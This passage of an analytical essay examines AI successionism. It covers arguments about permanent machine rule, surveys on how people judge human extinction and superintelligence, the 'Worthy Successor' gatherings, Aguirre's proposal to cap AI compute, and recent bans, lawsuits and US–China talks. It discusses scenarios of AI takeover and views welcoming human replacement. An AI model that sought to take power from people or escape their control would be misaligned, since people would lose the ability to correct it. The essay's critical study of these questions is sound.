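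But people under permanent machine rule could not remove a government that goes wrong, as voters together can. Suppose there is a 10% chance each century that the machine's aims change for the worse and nobody can correct them. The chance that it is still ruling well after 1,000 years is then only about 35%. Human governments go wrong far more often, but people can usually replace them eventually. Comfort can't make up for losing that protection, because people would have no way to get their comfort back if the machine began to rule badly.

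The economist Jakub Growiec goes further in an essay from January 2026. He thinks that losing control might be bad for people even if the machine never harmed them, and argues roughly as follows:

1. People generally try to control their surroundings. They try to survive, gather resources, use them efficiently and find new ways of doing all this.
2. What humanity really wants is what people would agree on if they knew more and thought more clearly. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, called this humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition".
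3. Since that volition grows out of the drive for control, it will always include humanity's survival and control over its own future.
4. So a superintelligence could give people a good future only by pursuing that volition for them, without putting its own control first.

Growiec can't imagine a concrete path to such a future. He also suspects people would refuse to accept a real loss of control, so even a peaceful takeover might be dystopian. If so, a superintelligence that faithfully served humanity's wishes would have to give much of its power back.

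The third step is doubtful. People seek most control as a means to something else, as when a farmer digs a well so that her crops won't depend on rain. If a machine guaranteed the water, she might happily give up the well. Growiec acknowledges that the drives he lists could serve almost any final goal, so they can't show that people want control for its own sake. People also give up a lot of control when they marry or have children, and many are glad they did. But they usually choose whom to marry, and few would let someone else make all their future choices, however wise that person was. So control may have some value of its own, though Growiec's argument doesn't establish how much.

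People might keep some of what they live for. A small human society living beside the machines, as Clarke pictured it, could run its own schools, settle its own quarrels and keep AI out of its chess tournaments and mathematics departments. Its members would need one another again, and they could make discoveries that were new to them. But they would still depend on the machines' permission, which the machines could withdraw. Britain's national government abolished the Greater London Council in 1986, even though Londoners had elected it for more than 20 years.

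## Who should decide, and what do people want?

Philosophers and engineers have done most of the arguing about whether machines should take humanity's place, but everyone else's lives would also depend on the outcome. Psychologists have asked ordinary people how bad human extinction would be, and pollsters have asked them whether companies should build superintelligence.

### How bad do people think extinction would be?

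The philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills nearly everyone, and one that kills everyone. Almost everybody agrees that the first is best and the last is worst, but Parfit asked which gap is bigger, the one between the first and second outcomes or the one between the second and third. People who think mainly of the victims will choose the first gap, because it contains most of the deaths, while those who think mainly of humanity's future will choose the second, because only extinction makes recovery impossible. Parfit expected most people to choose the first gap, though he thought the second was bigger.

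In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) put a version of this question to 1,251 people in Britain and 855 in the United States. In their version, 80% of people die in the middle outcome. They randomly assigned each participant to one of five scenarios. The table gives the share who thought the second gap was bigger, among those who ranked the three outcomes in the expected order.

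| Scenario | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| The catastrophes kill 80% or 100% of people | 23% | 19% |
| They kill zebras instead of people | 44% | 35% |
| They leave people unable to have children, but kill nobody | 47% | 29% |
| They kill people, and the text mentions the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| They kill people, and humanity has a very long and happy future unless it dies out | 77% | 67% |

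Parfit was right about how most people judge extinction. Schubert and colleagues think participants felt so strongly for the dead that they gave little thought to what would come afterwards. More people found extinction uniquely bad when the victims were zebras or when nobody was killed, although in the American sample the increase when nobody was killed could have been due to chance. Describing a wonderful future had by far the largest effect. It also raised the share who found extinction uniquely bad from 37% to 77% in a smaller sample of Oxford students.

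A successionist could welcome this result, because if extinction is so bad because it would prevent a wonderful future, machines that had such a future might make up for much of the loss. But the researchers described a future of happy people, and told participants that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture for ever. The experiment therefore can't show how people would judge a world in which happy machines preserved that knowledge and culture. Adding that scenario would be easy, and we would learn much more about attitudes to supersession.

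For *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (2026), Coleman, Caviola and colleagues asked two American samples and one Chinese sample about human extinction within the next 100 years. In each sample, 66% to 70% called it bad, 21% to 27% neither good nor bad, and 7% to 9% good. The question didn't mention machines, so the people who called extinction good weren't necessarily successionists. Some may have been thinking of the damage people do to nature.

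People thought extinction would be bad, but they didn't put preventing it first when they had to rank it against other issues. When asked about it on its own, 63% of Americans agreed that reducing the risk should be society's very highest priority. Another American sample ranked it sixth of eight issues on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, but thought it would have to reach 30% before preventing it should be the top priority. A 5% chance of 8 billion people dying amounts to 400 million expected deaths, so the participants either didn't think in terms of expected deaths or didn't really believe their own estimates.

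### What do people want from AI?

The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that about 64% of 2,000 American adults surveyed opposed developing superhuman AI under current conditions. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* breaks this down into 30% who thought it should never be developed and 34% who would allow it once people had confirmed that it was safe and controllable.

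The institute campaigns against building superintelligence. Its president, Max Tegmark, said that 95% of Americans don't want a race to build it, which goes further than the poll. Only 5% wanted companies to develop it as quickly as possible, but roughly another 11% were content with normal business processes, and others were undecided. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the full report by the polling firm Bryson Gillette, shows that respondents first read that supporters promised "enormous benefits" while critics warned of "extreme risks". In the poll, 66% thought possible human extinction was a good reason not to build superhuman AI and 67% thought solving all major scientific challenges was a good reason to build it, so many people must have agreed with both.

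Later polls found similar caution. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports a poll by the Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research in which 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. About eight in ten said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI down but not stop it.

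Support for a ban depends heavily on the alternatives offered. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* gives some results from its *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), which surveyed 1,007 likely voters in June. Voters preferred mandatory standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, and to an outright ban by 66% to 21%. When the pollsters described a local data centre with no AI-specific rules, 57% wanted to ban it, compared with 38% when they described one with mandatory safeguards. Quoting only one of those figures could make the public look much more or much less hostile to AI than it is.

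### Has anyone asked about replacement?

Pollsters have seldom asked directly whether machines should replace humanity. *Superintelligence survey* (Tegmark, 2017) asked readers to choose among 12 possible futures, including one in which machines replace people but treat them as honoured parents. Almost 15,000 people took part, but they chose to answer a questionnaire that accompanied Tegmark's book, so they aren't a representative sample of the public.

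Some young American voters say they would accept human disempowerment in government. Rasmussen Reports' *41% of young voters say they'd give AI government power* (2025) found that 41% of likely voters aged 18 to 39 would take power from most human lawmakers and give an advanced AI system control of most public policy, while 49% were opposed. The Christian Post adds that 36% would also let AI control rights such as free speech and religious practice.

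That result can be consistent with the Associated Press-NORC poll, in which people under 30 were more worried about AI than people over 60, because a young voter can distrust AI and distrust politicians even more. People can also easily tell a pollster that a machine should run the country, because nothing happens as a result. It would be better to ask whether voters could take the power back.

Anyone asking people whether machines should replace humanity would have to describe the machines. In *Should The Future Be Human?*, the blogger Scott Alexander considers whether they would be conscious, be distinct individuals, and care about things such as art and philosophy. Someone might accept successors with all of these traits but reject successors with none. Even then, many people may object to building successors at all. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026),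 59% of Americans agreed at least somewhat that using AI in science and technology, a much smaller step than building humanity's successors, will cross boundaries that nobody should cross.

### How common is successionism in the industry?

In June 2025 *Wired* described a Sunday symposium called "Worthy Successor" in a $30 million San Francisco mansion. According to the extract published by the Center for Genetics and Society, about 100 guests came to hear talks on the kind of AI that people would gladly let determine the future instead of humanity. The host, Daniel Faggella, wants successors to be conscious and able to keep developing new powers. He held another symposium that September at the New York Academy of Sciences, where Vox's Sigal Samuel met people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and think tanks that help shape American AI policy. The organisers let her name only the keynote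 speakers, because the guests knew their view was taboo.

Attendance is weak evidence for Samuel's conclusion that successionism is "not a fringe view", because some guests may have come out of curiosity or to argue. The former congressman Brad Carson came to argue, and said he wanted AI to remain a tool. Faggella told him that this was probably the only room in the country where most people would disagree with him. If Faggella was right, successionism is a minority view almost everywhere else.

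In a *Wall Street Journal* essay, David Price called people who are relaxed about the end of humanity "cheerful apocalyptics". Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* reports the essay's main interviews. Richard Sutton asked whether parents would want a button that could switch off a child who did wrong. Most wouldn't, but they do want police and courts that can stop the child from killing anyone as an adult. Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, said the people who think humans should get out of the way are few but hold very influential positions. He knows the industry well, but his claim is an impression rather than a count.

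Other estimates are no better supported. *Why I am not a successionist* says that a large fraction of the AI safety community would accept replacement by a good enough AI, but this is also an impression. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* argues that many people who develop AI are utilitarians, who want to maximise total well-being, and that utilitarianism could imply that AIs should replace humans. But a utilitarian who doubts that machines can feel anything would oppose this, so the number of utilitarians doesn't show how many successionists there are.

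Most public arguments about AI risk are not about successionism. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down the reasoning of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast, including 209 conclusions about existential risk. The optimists and pessimists differed mainly in their forecasts and beliefs about cause and effect. Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for example, disagree about how fast AI will advance and whether people could recover from failures, but both treat human extinction as unacceptable. However, people may avoid defending a taboo view on a popular podcast, so the study could miss successionists who speak freely only in private.

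### Torres's objection to the word

Torres thinks the term "AI successionism" is misleading because it leaves out the people in Silicon Valley who would rather become "posthuman" themselves, by enhancing their bodies or uploading their minds. Sam Altman of OpenAI, for instance, has said people must merge with machines to survive superintelligence, and has signed up with a company that offers to preserve his brain so that someone might upload it later.

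Torres divides the posthuman project into two steps, creating or becoming a new species and then letting it replace the old one. Many people who want the first step say ordinary humans could live on alongside the new species. Torres finds this totally implausible, since posthumans would see ordinary humans as useless and in the way.

The objection to the term is sound, because a survey that asked only about separate machines would miss people who want *Homo sapiens* to disappear by another route. But Torres also describes the whole movement as bound up with "pro-extinctionism", and that label is too broad. Someone who wants to live for 300 years with a better memory doesn't thereby want anyone to die out, even if Torres is right about what would follow. That prediction is also uncertain. Cars and tractors made most working horses useless, and people bred far fewer of them, but horses survived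 because people liked them.

### May a few companies take the risk for everyone?

Drivers endanger pedestrians without asking them. Few people think this is wrong, because the risk to each pedestrian is small, pedestrians also benefit from roads, and elected governments set the speed limits. A company that builds a superintelligence has a weaker case for endangering people without their consent. Its own staff may think the risk is large, nobody can avoid it, and the company decides most of the limits for itself. It also lacks public confidence, as only 27% of Americans have even some trust in businesses to use AI responsibly, according to Gallup (2026).

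The company could rightly reply that hardly anything would get built if everyone had to consent, since a single objector could stop any power station or vaccination programme. Consent therefore has to take some other form, such as permission from a government that the people at risk can vote out. This doesn't solve the problem across borders, because an American law could authorise an American company to endanger Nigerians, who have no vote in American elections.

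When many companies judge separately whether building a superintelligence is safe, the most optimistic one decides for everybody, because a company that sincerely thinks the risk is negligible may see no need for permission. Suppose building one now would be a mistake, and each of ten companies has an independent 10% chance of wrongly concluding that it is safe. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 65%. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. Real companies read the same research, so their mistakes are less independent, but the problem remains as long as any one of them can act alone.

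According to Bryson Gillette, Americans would most like international scientific organisations to decide whether and how to develop superhuman AI. National regulators came second, independent scientific organisations third and AI companies fourth. Scientists are the right people to estimate how likely a disaster is, but they have no special authority to say what chance of disaster other people should accept, or whether a world run by happy machines would be a good one.

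### Could a vote settle it?

A worldwide vote would be fairer than leaving the decision to ten companies, but a majority can't authorise everything. If 60% of people voted to let machines kill everyone, the other 40% would still have a right to live. A majority could more reasonably decide to stop having children and leave the Earth to machines, as long as the minority could refuse.

When de Garis asked his audiences to vote on building godlike machines, they could speak only for themselves. Future people can't vote on this, even though the decision might determine whether they ever exist. Wales has a commissioner who speaks for future generations, and the world could appoint someone similar. That person would have to guess what future people would want and decide whether to speak for human descendants or artificial ones.

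Timing also makes the vote unfair, because the next generation can reconsider a vote against superintelligence but may be unable to undo a permanent handover. Suppose humanity votes every ten years, and each time there is an independent 20% chance that the handover wins. The chance that it wins at least once in a century is 89%, even though each vote would probably go against it. If it had to win three votes in a row, the chance would fall to about 5%. People who want the decision to reflect humanity's settled judgement should therefore ask for large majorities in several votes, years apart, rather than a single vote that could reflect a temporary swing in opinion.

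### Aguirre's case for not building it

The physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, thinks humanity should refuse, at least for now. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, argues roughly as follows:

1. AI companies are trying to combine great autonomy, generality and intelligence in one system.
2. A system with all three, at a level above the best humans, would be beyond human control. It would be a second intelligent species instead of a tool.
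3. People would then give it power or it would take power, and the human era would be over.
4. Tools that lack at least one of the three could provide most of the benefits people want.
5. So governments should prevent the combination until humanity as a whole deliberately decides otherwise.

He adds that solving alignment wouldn't be enough. A superintelligence that obeyed its owners could still give a few companies power over everyone else, and a country might start a war to stop a rival from getting one first.

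The second step is the hardest to establish. Aguirre asks how people could control something they can neither understand nor predict. A patient can choose a different surgeon without understanding everything her surgeon does, but she relies on other doctors who do understand surgery. There might be nobody who understands a superintelligence well enough to help people in the same way. His worry is reasonable, but it doesn't show that such a machine would be "inherently uncontrollable".

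To carry out the plan, Aguirre wants governments to track and cap the computing power that companies use to train and run AI. He thinks inspectors could enforce the caps because only a handful of firms make the specialised chips. He would also make developers strictly liable for harm caused by systems that combine the three traits, so that victims wouldn't have to prove negligence. The riskiest systems would be regulated most heavily.

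A fixed cap on training compute would weaken over time. Suppose that every year researchers halve the computing power needed to train a given model. A model that needs eight times the permitted amount today would fit under the cap in three years, so governments would have to keep lowering the cap. The line between tools and successors is also hard to maintain, because autonomy comes in degrees and customers pay for more of it. Since Aguirre published his essay in March 2025, METR's time horizon for the best public models has risen from about an hour to as much as 27 hours.

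### The case against a halt

The strongest objection to waiting is that people will die in the meantime. About 60 million people die every year. If a superintelligence would prevent all those deaths, a year's delay would lead to as many deaths, on average, as a 0.75% chance of killing all 8 billion people now alive. On that assumption, someone who cares only about saving as many living people as possible should accept the delay only if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points.

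That assumption is very optimistic about superintelligence, which would still have to test its cures and persuade people to use them. If it prevented only a tenth of the deaths, the delay would need to lower the risk by only 0.075 points. The kind of tools Aguirre recommends might also prevent some of those deaths during the delay. For anyone who values future generations, an even smaller reduction in risk would justify a delay.

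A dying patient has a strong claim to a cure that exists, and a government that banned safe medical research would owe her an explanation. It is much less clear that she has a claim to have others endanger everyone to find a cure, so a ban that prevents this may not wrong her. Her interest in living longer still counts, so a government shouldn't keep the ban once the reasons for it are gone.

A halt could also fail or be abused. The Los Angeles Times reports that President Trump opposes slowing AI development because China might gain an advantage. If only some countries stopped, the least cautious might build the first superintelligence. Enforcing a worldwide halt would require inspectors with access to computers everywhere, and a tyrant could use that power for other purposes. A permanent halt might even count as an existential catastrophe if it prevented most of what humanity could achieve.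 These are good reasons to make a halt international, limited in scope and open to review, but poor reasons to race, since there would be no inspectors in a race.

### Attempts to choose

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that it would be safe and controllable. Transformer lists Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and five Nobel laureates among the signatories. Fortune (2025) counted more than 1,000 others.

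The first condition would rule out Faggella's worthy successor, however wise, because a machine that steers the future by itself isn't under anyone's control. Under the second, the public could refuse even a safe superintelligence. But the statement doesn't specify which public has to agree, how anyone would measure agreement, or who would enforce the ban.

Some campaigners have since turned to the courts. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued five AI developers in San Francisco in November 2026 to stop them from developing more advanced models. The nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and quote the companies' leaders on the danger to humanity. A court could make the companies produce evidence and defend their decisions in public.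 But a judge would have to apply laws that weren't written with human extinction in mind, and an order from California wouldn't bind a laboratory in Beijing. The suit may also make executives less willing to voice their fears publicly.

Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January 2027, to improve security and alignment. The public had no more say in this decision than in the race to build AI. The delay shows that a leading company can wait without being legally required to, which counts against the idea that nobody can choose to slow down. It also shows how little one company can achieve alone. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by only two or three days.

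Governments could do more, and the United States and China have begun to talk. After a summit in September 2026, the American government announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. When Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). In the Chinese account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

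Only about a fifth of humanity lives in those two countries, so an agreement between them wouldn't mean that everyone had consented. But most of the leading AI companies are based there, and a worldwide limit would have little effect without those countries. Taken literally, the Chinese phrase would rule out every form of supersession in which machines govern, including a handover that people wanted. The phrase also matches what eight in ten Americans say they want from their own government. Neither country has explained how it would check that the other was keeping its word.
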